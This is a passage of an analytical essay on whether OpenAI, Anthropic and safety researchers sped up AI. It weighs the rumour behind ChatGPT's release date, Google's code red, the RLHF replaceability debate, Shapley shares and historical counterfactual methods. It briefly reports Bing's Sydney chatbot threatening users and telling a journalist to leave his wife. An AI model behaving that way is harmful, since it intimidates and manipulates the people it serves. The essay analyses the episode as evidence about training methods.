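OpenAI's launch announcement on 30 November supports the feedback explanation, as it gave users' feedback as a purpose of the release. But we would expect OpenAI to say this whatever its real reason, since companies rarely announce that they are launching a product because they heard a rumour. A wish for feedback also better explains why OpenAI was willing to release an older model than why it was suddenly in a hurry. GPT-4 had finished training in August, and feedback would have been just as useful in September.

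Fear of Google or another company is the most serious rival explanation, because it also accounts for the hurry. Google had been letting small numbers of people try its conversational model since August. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, on 15 November and withdrew the public demonstration two days later after users found it inventing facts. Roose's phrase "rival companies" could refer to any of them, and the only reason to single out Anthropic is that later witnesses named it.

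Press coverage of the Oakland trial has not revealed any message from November 2022 that gives Anthropic as OpenAI's reason for releasing ChatGPT when it did. Few of OpenAI's internal messages from that month are public, so the lack of such a message is only weak evidence against the claim.

### Not proven

We start with four explanations for ChatGPT's release date and no strong reason to prefer one, so we give the rumour about Anthropic a prior probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

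| Test | Result | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the rumour set the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders knew | Passed | 1.12 | 27% |
| Heard before setting the date | Passed, but only on the witnesses' word | 1 | 27% |
| Could have waited | Passed | 1.19 | 31% |
| Witnesses give Anthropic as the reason | Passed | 3.5 | 61% |
| Message from the time | None found | 0.95 | 60% |

The second test would normally multiply the odds by 1.58. But anyone who says the rumour caused the rush will also say the rumour came before the order to launch, whether or not the story is true. Counting both statements would wrongly raise the final probability from 60% to 70%.

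The probability that OpenAI would otherwise have waited until the end of February depends mostly on the plan for March. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, only two weeks after the three-month mark, so a launch a few weeks before GPT-4 would make the claim false. Reuters' sources also said only that officials had considered March "at one point". Suppose there is a 70% chance that, just before the rumour, OpenAI planned to launch in March or later, and an 80% chance that nothing else, such as a rumour about Google or a decision to release Schulman's chat interface first, would have brought the launch forward. The chance of a three-month wait is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

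Multiplying 60% by 56% gives about 34% for the whole claim. The rumour probably brought ChatGPT forward by some amount, but the claim that it did so by three months or more is unproven and more likely false than true.

The least certain numbers are the chances of passing each test if something else set the date. Halving all of them raises the probability that the rumour set the date from 60% to 92%. Doubling them lowers it to 36%, with the chances for the hoop tests capped at 95% because they would otherwise exceed 100%. At 95%, passing a hoop test is no evidence that the rumour set the date. The table combines these results with a lower and a higher chance that OpenAI would otherwise have waited three months.

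| Chances of passing if something else set the date | 30% chance of a three-month wait | 56% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 11% | 20% | 29% |
| As first set | 18% | 34% | 48% |
| Halved | 28% | 52% | 74% |

The claim is more likely true than false in only two of the nine cells. Someone nearly certain that the rumour caused the rush should still doubt the claim unless they also think OpenAI would have stuck to March.

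For this reason, the missing document that would change the answer most is OpenAI's launch schedule from early November 2022, just before the rumour arrived. If it listed the chatbot for January, the claim's probability would fall from 34% to about 2%. If it listed March, the probability would rise to about 46%. Both figures allow a 5% chance that the schedule did not reflect the real plan. The smoking gun, a message from Altman telling staff to hurry because of Anthropic, would raise the probability only to about 54%, because it would not show how long OpenAI had meant to wait. With both the message and a schedule listing March, the probability would be about 74%.

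Amodei draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. He said on the podcast that because Anthropic waited, "probably the world gained a few months". He was comparing what happened with a history in which Anthropic released Claude in the summer of 2022. The critic compares it with a history in which Anthropic had no chatbot. Both could be right, because Anthropic may have delayed the race by holding Claude back and still have brought it forward by building Claude.

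### Google's response

Even a proven speed-up of three months would matter little if ChatGPT left other companies' plans unchanged. The critic's next claim is that ChatGPT did change them, and the evidence for this is much better than the evidence for the speed-up. If the claim is true, the companies should have changed course after 30 November and not before. A smoking gun would be internal records in which the companies gave ChatGPT as the reason, or similar accounts from several insiders at different companies.

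Google passes the first of these tests easily. It already had a capable chatbot, and GPT-3 had not changed its leaders' plans. In *Empire of AI*, Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them.

Within about three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's management had declared a "code red" and was reassigning teams to build AI products. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily work in 2019, came in to review the plans. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

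Suppose there was a 90% chance of an emergency like this within a month if ChatGPT had changed Google's plans, and a 3% chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio is 30, which would take someone from even odds to 97% confidence that ChatGPT changed Google's plans. The 3% could be too low, because Google might have been about to change course anyway, but even at 15% the result would be 86%.

The *New York Times* reporters quoted by New Savanna found the same change at other large technology companies. They interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers and used corporate documents and audio recordings, so their account is much stronger than one based on a few former employees of a single firm. The companies already had similar technology, but fears of rogue chatbots and of legal and economic trouble had held them back. After ChatGPT, their leaders cared more about being first. Barrington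 Hills Observer's *The Race to Dominate A.I* (2023), a reprinted news report, quotes an internal email that is close to a smoking gun. In it, a Microsoft executive wrote that speed was "even more important than ever".

According to *The race of the AI labs heats up* (The Economist, early 2023), the Chinese search company Baidu was reportedly planning to add a chatbot to its search engine that March. The date fits a reaction to ChatGPT, but Baidu had been training large language models for years, and without seeing its internal plans we can't tell how much ChatGPT changed them.

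Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI is a popular piece of evidence, but it does badly on the timing test. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* lists it among the events that followed the launch. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2022, before the launch, that Microsoft was already in advanced talks to invest more. ChatGPT's success may have made the deal larger or quicker, but it didn't start the negotiations.

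Overall spending changed more slowly than plans. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $31.5 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. The small rise in 2023 is a poor measure of how the code red affected spending, because Alphabet was spending less on offices and more on computers for AI. Chip sales are a more direct measure. Nvidia's revenue from data centres rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2023 to $10.3 billion in the next one. That is about the delay we would expect if companies changed their plans over the winter and then had to order chips and wait for them.

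The real history still has to be compared with the right alternative, in which OpenAI launches its chatbot alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Google's managers would probably have panicked in March instead of December. They might have panicked sooner, because Microsoft was already building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing, and released the result on 7 February. If Microsoft had kept to that date without ChatGPT's example, Google's code red would have come only about seven weeks later than it did.

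The effect on spending could have been smaller still. If boards set spending by the capability of the best public model, GPT-4 would have persuaded them in the spring of 2023 with or without ChatGPT. But if companies first need several months to hire people, raise money and find chips, a later alarm would have delayed everything that followed. Google's budgets and product plans from November 2022 would help distinguish these possibilities by showing how much it planned to spend on language models before ChatGPT's release.

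## Would someone else have done it anyway?

If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back until March 2023, another company might have released a popular chatbot first. People accused of speeding up AI often defend themselves by saying that someone else would soon have done the same. An action is replaceable to the extent that this is true. The defence is sometimes right, but it needs an estimate of how long the substitute would have taken and what it would have been like.

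### The wait and the difference

When people do something that others would have done later, their action has two effects. The result arrives earlier than the others would have produced it. The world also gets the original version instead of the later one, which might have been safer or more dangerous.

effect of the action = effect of the wait + difference between the original and the substitute

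Suppose a laboratory publishes a new training method. We think there is a 50% chance that another group would have published it 3 months later, a 30% chance that this would have taken 12 months, and a 20% chance that it would have taken 36. The mean wait is:

0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 36 = 12.3 months

The least likely case contributes 7.2 of those months, more than half. Someone who says a rival was probably about three months behind may be right about the most likely wait and still understate the average by a factor of four. The average also depends heavily on a probability that is hard to judge. Moving ten percentage points from the 3-month case to the 36-month case raises the average to 15.6 months.

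The mean is a good summary if every lost month does about the same damage. A critic who claims a speed-up of at least six months needs the probability that the wait would have been that long, which is 50% here. If there is some chance that nobody else would ever have done it, the mean is infinite unless the investigator stops counting at some date. With a limit of ten years, a 5% chance of "never" adds six months to the mean.

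Founders of "safer" laboratories mostly argue that the substitute would have been worse. Suppose that each month of speed-up raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and that a more careless founder would have added another 0.2 points. With a mean wait of 12.3 months, founding the laboratory adds about 0.12 points by speeding up development and avoids 0.2 by keeping the careless founder out, so the risk falls slightly. These numbers are invented, but founders who make this argument have to prove that the substitute would have been worse, that their own laboratory stayed better, and that its arrival kept the careless founder out. If both laboratories end up in the race, the 0.2 points are not avoided.

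An action can cause harm even if someone else would have done the same thing a day later. If OpenAI's safety team had not developed RLHF, engineers elsewhere in the company might have done so at once, but they would have had to drop other work. By developing it, the safety team may have sped up whatever those engineers worked on instead. This effect is usually harder to trace than the delay before someone else would have acted, and people who argue that it would have happened anyway tend to leave it out.

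### The dispute over RLHF

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI. He thought that someone was certain to develop the method once it mattered commercially. He also thought RLHF did not matter much yet, because supervised fine-tuning, which he called imitation learning, worked nearly as well.

His evidence included comparisons of two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. The comparisons he had seen found a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. In his view, a ChatGPT trained only on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

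Oliver Habryka disagreed on both points. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He asked why, if the method was bound to appear, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built it in the year and a half between them. Anthropic had, but many of its staff were the same people. The interval from the opening of GPT-3 to the launch of ChatGPT was in fact nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument. Christiano replied that the underlying models had also improved a great deal in that time. If so, the need for a better base model explains part of the delay.

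DeepMind published an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022, but it is not clearly the independent laboratory that Habryka was asking for. *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective by a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, points out that Geoffrey Irving led the Sparrow project. Irving had started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models with RLHF before he moved to DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, later admitted that he had expected the approach to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". The three laboratories with RLHF chatbots in 2022 therefore drew on a common source. Their chatbots show that the method worked, but are weak evidence that anyone else would have developed it.

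Christiano suggested John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, as the person who would have done it instead. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have used RLHF or found something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman also cared about safety and would probably have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF was holding back commercial products. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. According to *What just happened?*, Schulman had described an earlier project, WebGPT, partly as safety research, which attracted safety-minded colleagues. ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code.

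The two men disagreed partly about which counterfactual to consider. If only the people who developed RLHF had turned to other problems, Schulman would still have been at OpenAI, and the wait for someone else to do the work would probably have been short. If everyone whom safety arguments could have moved had turned to other problems, Schulman would have too, and the wait would have depended on companies that had shown little interest.

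### Discounting the benefits as well

Replaceability reduces the credit for an action as much as the blame. If RLHF was coming anyway, so were most of its benefits. Habryka recalled that the same people who called the method inevitable had also told him their work on it mattered because nobody else was likely to do it.

Christiano said he had always expected RLHF to arrive, but that developing it early let researchers start sooner on the next problem, which was how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. The value of the early start therefore depends on what the researchers did with it. *What just happened?* concludes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size, so the researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and meanwhile worked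 on things that suited smaller models. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of the work.

In *the ai people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor applied the same reasoning to the whole safety movement. The contributor argued that AI might have developed much the same way without the movement, because customers don't want a black box and companies therefore had their own reasons to make AI understandable. The contributor accepted that the money and effort might then have done more good if spent on malaria nets. Anyone who uses replaceability to excuse safety researchers should also be prepared to consider that conclusion.

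### Sydney as a test of the substitute

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing that sometimes called itself Sydney. It threatened several users and told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka treated this as a test of the next best alternative to RLHF, and thought the result was commercially hopeless. A commenter in the same discussion blamed poor training rather than the lack of RLHF. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither of those had RLHF.

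We can estimate how strongly Sydney's behaviour supports the claim that a company needed RLHF to make an acceptable chatbot. Suppose that if the claim is true, a chatbot trained without RLHF would have an 80% chance of going wrong this badly. If supervised fine-tuning was good enough, the chance might still be 30%, because Microsoft was in a hurry and some users were trying to provoke the model. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7. But Gwern was guessing that Sydney was trained without RLHF. If we allow a 30% chance that it did have RLHF, and that its behaviour is then not evidence either way, the ratio falls to about 2.2. Someone who began with even odds should end up about 68% confident that RLHF was needed, which is far from certain.

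The answer also depends on what "acceptable" means. Microsoft kept the chatbot online and limited each conversation to five turns, the sort of crude fix that Christiano had expected companies to find, but Meta had withdrawn its Galactica demo within days. A participant in the RLHF discussion suggested that the method's advantage might lie more in preventing bad answers than in producing good ones, and that managers decide whether to launch largely on the basis of the bad ones. If so, comparisons of average quality, like those Christiano relied on, would miss most of the commercial effect.

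Other evidence on training methods is mixed. In OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, the RLHF models it announced in January 2022, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. *What just happened?* cites this against Christiano and reads the InstructGPT paper as showing the same result even when the larger model had supervised fine-tuning. It also reports a caution from Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI testing organisation METR, that the comparison probably favours the small model because it had been trained to please the labellers.

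The best evidence for Christiano's view came in May 2023. Researchers at Meta and several universities fine-tuned a large model, LIMA, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. In 65% of comparisons, people rated its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's. The researchers acknowledged that a hostile prompt could easily make it answer poorly, which is the weakness that worried managers.

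Two months later, Meta's paper on Llama 2 gave some evidence for each side. Many of the researchers wrote that they had at first preferred supervised training, but then found reinforcement learning highly effective for its cost. An independent group would thus have started with the substitute, as Christiano expected, but its product would have been worse until it tried RLHF. Also in 2023, a Stanford team published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's comparisons of answers without reinforcement learning. This suggests that the human comparisons were harder to do without than the reinforcement learning. But the team derived the method from the mathematics of RLHF, so its discovery can't show that somebody would have found it sooner had RLHF not existed.

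Christiano was probably right that someone could have built a popular chatbot in 2022 without RLHF. Habryka's doubts about whether a cautious company would have released one are also reasonable. But OpenAI was less cautious than most, so it seems more likely than not that it would have released a version of ChatGPT with only supervised fine-tuning within months. A long delay is still possible, and even a small chance of one adds a good deal to the expected delay.

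### How quickly others find an idea

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from the London AI safety company Conjecture, questioned the assumption that someone always picks up a good idea. Markets become efficient only when many informed people compete to exploit every opportunity. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and they were under little commercial pressure, so an obvious improvement could go unused for years.

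The example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew the trick a few years before it became common knowledge. Laboratories then trained their models to do it. *What just happened?* adds that a researcher known as Janus knew of it more than a year before it became mainstream, and apparently kept fairly quiet to avoid speeding up AI. The trick was obviously useful and required no special equipment, yet it still took more than a year to become widely known.

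Ideas that people deliberately hold back are unusually good evidence on replaceability, because investigators can measure how long others take to find them. A commenter on *What just happened?* described an early 2023 retreat where a research group, ACS, discussed giving models a scratchpad to think in and building better software around them. The group considered these easy ways to make AI more capable and did not write them up. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The commenter complained that a group gets almost no credit for a step it doesn't take. Decisions to hold back also leave few records, so investigators will seldom hear of them.

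For published inventions, one can look for independent discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. For many discoveries with a single author, others were close and stopped when they read that someone had got there first.

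Merton's point weakens part of Habryka's argument. After June 2017 nobody needed to invent RLHF, because the paper was public, so the lack of later inventors is only weak evidence that nobody else would have invented it. But copying a published method is easier than inventing it. If companies without OpenAI alumni hadn't applied it to their chatbots in five years, they were probably not about to invent it either. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas, used a related method before 2010, training simple agents from human ratings. Someone would therefore probably have combined the same idea with large neural networks eventually, but the date is much less certain.

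Lists of multiple discoveries can also make the wait for someone else to make a discovery look shorter than it was. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists independently rediscovered them in 1900. That cluster makes the laws look ripe for discovery in 1900, but nobody else had found them in the 34 years after Mendel's paper. If biologists had read it when it came out, they could have had the laws a generation earlier.

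### Rival teams and the gap to the runner-up

Another team already working on the same thing is better evidence that it would soon have happened anyway than a general belief that the conditions were right. In 2022 Google had LaMDA, DeepMind had Sparrow, Anthropic had Claude, and Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August. Any of them could technically have taken ChatGPT's place. But Google and Anthropic had decided against a general release, and BlenderBot 3 had not started a race. An investigator should therefore ask separately when a rival could have done the same thing, when it would have chosen to, and whether its version would have had the same effect.

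How long a model stays ahead of its rivals roughly indicates how soon someone else would have released its equal. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of capability. In its 2026 data, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the median lead since February 2024 has been about seven weeks. A developer that releases the best model now can often claim that the world would have had its equal within a month or two anyway, but that claim was hard to make in 2023.

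But a lead is an imperfect measure of the wait. Rivals learn from the leader's example, hire its staff and raise money on the strength of its success, so without the leader they might have taken longer. But the true wait is shorter if they have already finished a comparable model and are holding it back, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. The median also doesn't reflect the size of unusually long leads, which contribute most to the average. And a rival that reaches the same score by copying a method might not have invented that method itself. The seven weeks are therefore a fair first guess for the effect of withholding one model, but a poor one for the effect of never inventing RLHF or never founding OpenAI.

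### Harm that nobody answers for

Each person in a group can truthfully say that someone else would have done it, even when the group as a whole made a large difference. Suppose three laboratories, all founded by people worried about AI, would be ready to release a dangerous product in months 0, 3 and 6, and the next company would be ready in month 60. If only the first laboratory holds back, the release is delayed by 3 months. If only the second or only the third holds back, there is no delay. If all three hold back, the delay is 60 months. Judging each laboratory by its separate effect therefore leaves no one responsible for 57 of those months.

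*What just happened?* argues that this is roughly what happened with ChatGPT. The most likely substitutes for OpenAI's safety-minded researchers were safety-minded researchers at other laboratories, and each group justified its work by pointing to the others. Conjecture had made a similar objection in 2023, that small accelerations would quickly add up if every safety researcher dismissed them as inevitable.

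The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation, is one way to divide the whole effect among the actors. We imagine the actors joining one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order. For example, two laboratories might cause a race to begin 12 months early. If either laboratory is enough to start the race, the first to join adds 12 months and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second adds 12 months. Each laboratory joins first in one of the two possible orders, so each averages 6 months in both cases.

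| | Either laboratory is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of A alone holding back | 0 months | 12 months |
| Effect of B alone holding back | 0 months | 12 months |
| Sum of the but-for effects | 0 months | 24 months |
| Shapley share of A | 6 months | 6 months |
| Shapley share of B | 6 months | 6 months |
| Sum of the Shapley shares | 12 months | 12 months |

In the first case, which is overdetermined, the but-for effects add up to less than the real total, and in the second they add up to more. The Shapley shares always add up to the real total. For the three laboratories above, the shares are 22.5, 19.5 and 18 months, so the third laboratory gets a large share even though its own release changed nothing.

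Shapley shares are a poor guide to decisions, however. They are the same in both columns of the table, even though laboratory A can prevent the whole speed-up by holding back in one case and none of it in the other. They also depend on which actors are counted. If a third laboratory could also have started the race alone, each share would fall from 6 months to 4. The shares are useful for dividing responsibility afterwards, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the other laboratories will do, including whether they would hold back too.

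*What just happened?* recommends that people act as though they were choosing for many others as well as themselves. Colleagues copy one another, one laboratory's conduct makes others more willing to do the same, and people who reason alike tend to reach the same decision. The advice is sound if others would follow. But if only the first of the three laboratories stops, it gains the world 3 months and gives up whatever influence it had over the next 57 months. Someone who relies on the rule should therefore have evidence that the other laboratories would follow.

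### Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent years funding work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. People have often asked him why he invests in a technology he thinks could be catastrophic. He answers that critics wrongly assume AI would develop much more slowly without his money, since well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds. If he had refused, he argues, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the founders. The investment also increases what he can give to safety work, which he thinks needs his money most if AI advances quickly.

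Tallinn concedes that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which says people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If every investor worried about AI reasons as he does, their combined money may matter even though each of them could be replaced. He was also concerned about signalling approval of Anthropic, and discussed it at around that time with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leading critics of AI development. He thinks the names of safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he is unsure. He still doesn't find it obvious that the world would be better if he had declined to invest.

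Wei Dai, a computer scientist and early writer on decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn cited his refusal as an example of the decision-theory objection, but Dai replied that he had not relied on any such theory. He doubts that people's decisions are similar enough for it to apply. He mainly wanted to avoid endorsing Anthropic's plans, taking part in something he thought raised the risk, and gaining a financial reason to think well of the company.

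Tallinn's claim about the wait is plausible. Adept, a start-up with a founder from OpenAI, raised $65 million in April 2022, before ChatGPT made such investments fashionable. His claim about the difference needs more support. He believes that the founders chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy. If so, his money may have had little effect on when Anthropic started but still affected what kind of company it was. It might have made Anthropic slower to sell products, which he would consider a benefit. It might also have helped Anthropic hire talented people who would otherwise have avoided a frontier laboratory, which his critics would consider a harm. Showing that someone else would have invested wouldn't tell us whether either effect occurred. Tallinn also has a large financial interest in the answer, so early emails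 from recruits explaining why they joined would be better evidence than his judgement.

### Whether belief in AGI made researchers easier to replace

In mid-2026, commenters on LessWrong argued about whether safety researchers are now easier to replace than they were. Until a few years ago, most machine learning researchers did not take seriously the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. One commenter argued that safety researchers had therefore done only a small part of all the work on making AI more capable, but a much larger part of the work by people deliberately aiming at AGI, which was how they came to help create the leading laboratories. Now that taking AGI seriously is common, one more person who takes up safety research should speed AI up far less.

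An opponent replied that most of the new believers talk about AGI because it has become respectable, and that few of them, even at OpenAI and DeepMind, take seriously the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. The opponent thought that people at Anthropic do, and that this had helped the company catch up from far behind. On this view, people who work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like are scarce, and they are still hard to replace because others follow the route they describe.

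Epoch AI's seven-week median lead favours the first view for new models, since a laboratory with a decisive advantage from rare beliefs might be expected to stay ahead for longer. But the median also fits the second view if a few original people decide the direction and every laboratory quickly follows. To tell the two views apart, an investigator could find out how many laboratories had begun work on each of the main advances since 2022, such as models that reason before answering, before they heard that a rival was doing it.

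## Judging whether an alternative history is plausible

Every use of the but-for test and every estimate of how long a substitute would have taken to appear describes a history that never happened.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to test a causal claim. They can look for real cases that resemble the one in question but lack the supposed cause, or they can imagine the same case without it. The release of ChatGPT has no close parallel, so its critics and defenders mostly have to imagine what would have happened without it. Fearon asks researchers who use this second method to describe the imagined case explicitly enough for others to criticize it.

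He criticises Alfred Stepan's study of the 1964 military coup in Brazil for leaving the description unfinished. Stepan blamed the coup partly on President João Goulart, who sought the left's support and then treated mutinous sailors leniently. But Stepan did not explain what would have happened if Goulart had kept his divided coalition together. If no civilian could have governed Brazil for long, Goulart's choices mattered less. People leave a similar gap when they say that OpenAI's directors threw away their influence by firing Altman in November 2023. They need to say what the directors should have done instead, and whether directors who kept their seats could have restrained him.

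### Six criteria

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria for deciding which alternative histories deserve serious attention. The table applies them to invented claims about AI.

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity: name the change and the result, and change one cause at a time | If OpenAI had held its chatbot back until March 2023, Google would not have declared a code red in December 2022 | If people had taken safety seriously, AI would be in better hands |
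| Logical consistency: the assumptions must fit the change and each other | If OpenAI had charged for ChatGPT from the first day, fewer people would have tried it that week | If nobody had believed in larger models, OpenAI would have spent Microsoft's billion dollars on robots (it wanted the money largely to train larger models) |
| Minimal rewrite: alter as few known facts as possible | Anthropic releases Claude in the summer of 2022 | America and China ban large training runs in 2016 |
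| Fit with theory | If chips had cost twice as much in 2019, OpenAI would have trained a smaller GPT-3 | If Google had launched a popular chatbot in 2021, OpenAI would have lost interest in chatbots |
| Fit with statistical regularities | With a tenth of the computing power, GPT-3 would have predicted text somewhat less well | With a tenth of the computing power, GPT-3 would have written gibberish |
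| Testable implications: the same reasoning must predict something we can check | Without ChatGPT, Google would have kept its chatbot private for fear of embarrassment (so it should have held back other risky products, as it did with its image generator Imagen in 2022) | Without OpenAI, some other company would have played exactly the same part, whatever its aims or staff |

A clear counterfactual needs a precise contrast, as the RLHF claim did. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, considers a history in which Archduke Franz Ferdinand survives his visit to Sarajevo in 1914. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently if the assassin had killed only the archduke's wife than if nobody had attacked the couple. But each added detail makes the imagined history less likely, so Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail.

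The minimal-rewrite rule applies only to the change itself, and the results may be enormous. Levy considers a change especially good if it was more likely at the time than what actually happened. He also favors changes to close elections. A few ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, and everything else about the United States could have stayed the same. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a much worse starting point for asking whether the Cold War was avoidable, because whatever made the country democratic would have changed much else by then.

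The plausibility of an alternative decision also depends on why people didn't choose it. If they overlooked it, imagining that they chose it is a small change, but if they thought its drawbacks were too great, we have to change their reasons too. Anthropic had a working assistant in 2022 and chose to hold it back, so its release is fairly easy to imagine. Google's managers feared for the company's reputation, so to imagine Google releasing its chatbot in 2021, we have to imagine managers more willing to take risks, who might also have made other decisions differently.

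The philosopher of history Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, denies that the rule is universal. He argues that if an outcome would not have happened without some condition, the condition helps explain it, even if its absence is far-fetched. He still finds the rule useful in practice, because we have few real cases to compare with a far-fetched world.

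Theory and statistics help less than the table suggests. Levy notes that international relations has few well-established laws, and he would accept other evidence, such as documents showing what leaders intended to do if things went differently. In AI, researchers have measured quite precisely how a language model's errors fall as its computing power rises, but they have no comparable measurements of how company boards react to a rival's product. An analyst can therefore estimate precisely how good a smaller GPT-3 would have been, but can only guess whether any customer would have noticed the difference.

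### Cotenability

Fearon thinks the central question about any counterfactual is whether it is cotenable, a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. When we infer the result of an imagined change, we rely on other facts that we hold fixed. The change is cotenable with those facts if they could still have been true had the change happened.

The standard example of an implausible alternative history comes from the economic historian Robert Fogel, who asked how the American economy would have grown in the nineteenth century without railways. As Levy tells it, Fogel assumed that other technologies would have replaced them, including more canals and eventually the car. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to develop the car would also have been able to develop the railway. Levy suggests that one way to answer this objection is to suppose that laws or political pressure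 blocked only railways.

Elster went further and argued that we may not imagine away an event if our theories imply that it had to happen. Fearon rejected this. An inevitable event can still cause other things, so someone who thinks a laboratory like OpenAI was bound to appear can still ask what effects it had. To defeat a counterfactual, a critic has to show that the imagined change would have brought other changes with it that would have altered the result.

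Scott Sagan made an argument of this kind about the First World War. Some scholars blame the war on a "cult of the offensive", the belief in 1914 that whoever attacked first would win quickly. Sagan replied that governments without this belief would have faced a different strategic problem, which might also have led to war. A counterfactual that removes the belief therefore has to change the strategic problem too.

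A critic would make the same mistake by arguing that, without its talk of safety and benefiting humanity, OpenAI would have been an ordinary laboratory with the same researchers. Several of its first researchers turned down better-paid jobs elsewhere, partly because they liked its mission, so we can't simply assume that they would have joined without it. Fearon expects small causes, such as a particular policy decision, to usually pass this test more easily than large ones, such as nationalism. For the same reason, one grant is easier to judge than the whole AI safety movement.

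Virmajoki thinks people make too much of how a change comes about. He imagines a morning with no oatmeal in his kitchen. If he had not gone shopping, there would probably be no bread either, but if his children had eaten the oatmeal, he would have had bread instead. He thinks someone who wants to know what the oatmeal contributed should imagine the oatmeal gone and the bread still there. This method works for asking what OpenAI contributed, but less well for asking whether its founders should have acted differently, because people can only change history by taking some particular action.

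### Distance and streetcars

Levy argues that confidence in an alternative history should fall with each added step, because other events have more chances to interfere. He cites Fearon's later work on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The next few changes are easy to predict, but small disturbances can make a grid's distant future unpredictable, and societies are far more complicated than grids.

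Some outcomes, however, are easier to predict over the long term than the short term. Levy notes that this is true of the overall value of the stock market, and it may also be true of the price of computing. We can be fairly confident that a given amount of computing would have been cheaper in 2025 than in 2015 even without OpenAI, but much less confident about which company would have led the industry.

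Later events may also push history back towards its real course. American escalation in Vietnam followed a Vietcong attack on a base at Pleiku in 1965, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if this attack hadn't led to escalation, a similar event would have. Levy calls such events redirecting counterfactuals. If each year brought a 40% chance of another event able to start an AI race, the chance of at least one in three years would be 78% (1 − 0.6³).

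People can also create another trigger for the same outcome themselves. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that if the archduke had survived in 1914, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany to adopt a defensive plan by 1917, and war would have become much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders could have foreseen this, which would have given them an even stronger reason to start a war before Russia grew too strong. An alternative history in which a company falls behind without responding needs the same check, since its managers would probably notice and act.

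### A world without warnings

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum tells a long alternative history of AI. Its author objects to critics who blame Eliezer Yudkowsky and effective altruists for speeding up AI, yet assume that without them the world would have had more time and the same concern for safety. In this history, nobody gives early warnings, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Cloud companies introduce modest language models as dull office software, which becomes widely noticed in 2025. The companies discover late that larger models work much better, then scale up very quickly on 2027 hardware. By the end, automated systems control much of the economy and hardly anyone has thought about the danger.

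The story contains several changes, and they do not all follow from the first.

| Change | Does it follow from removing the warnings? |
|---|---|
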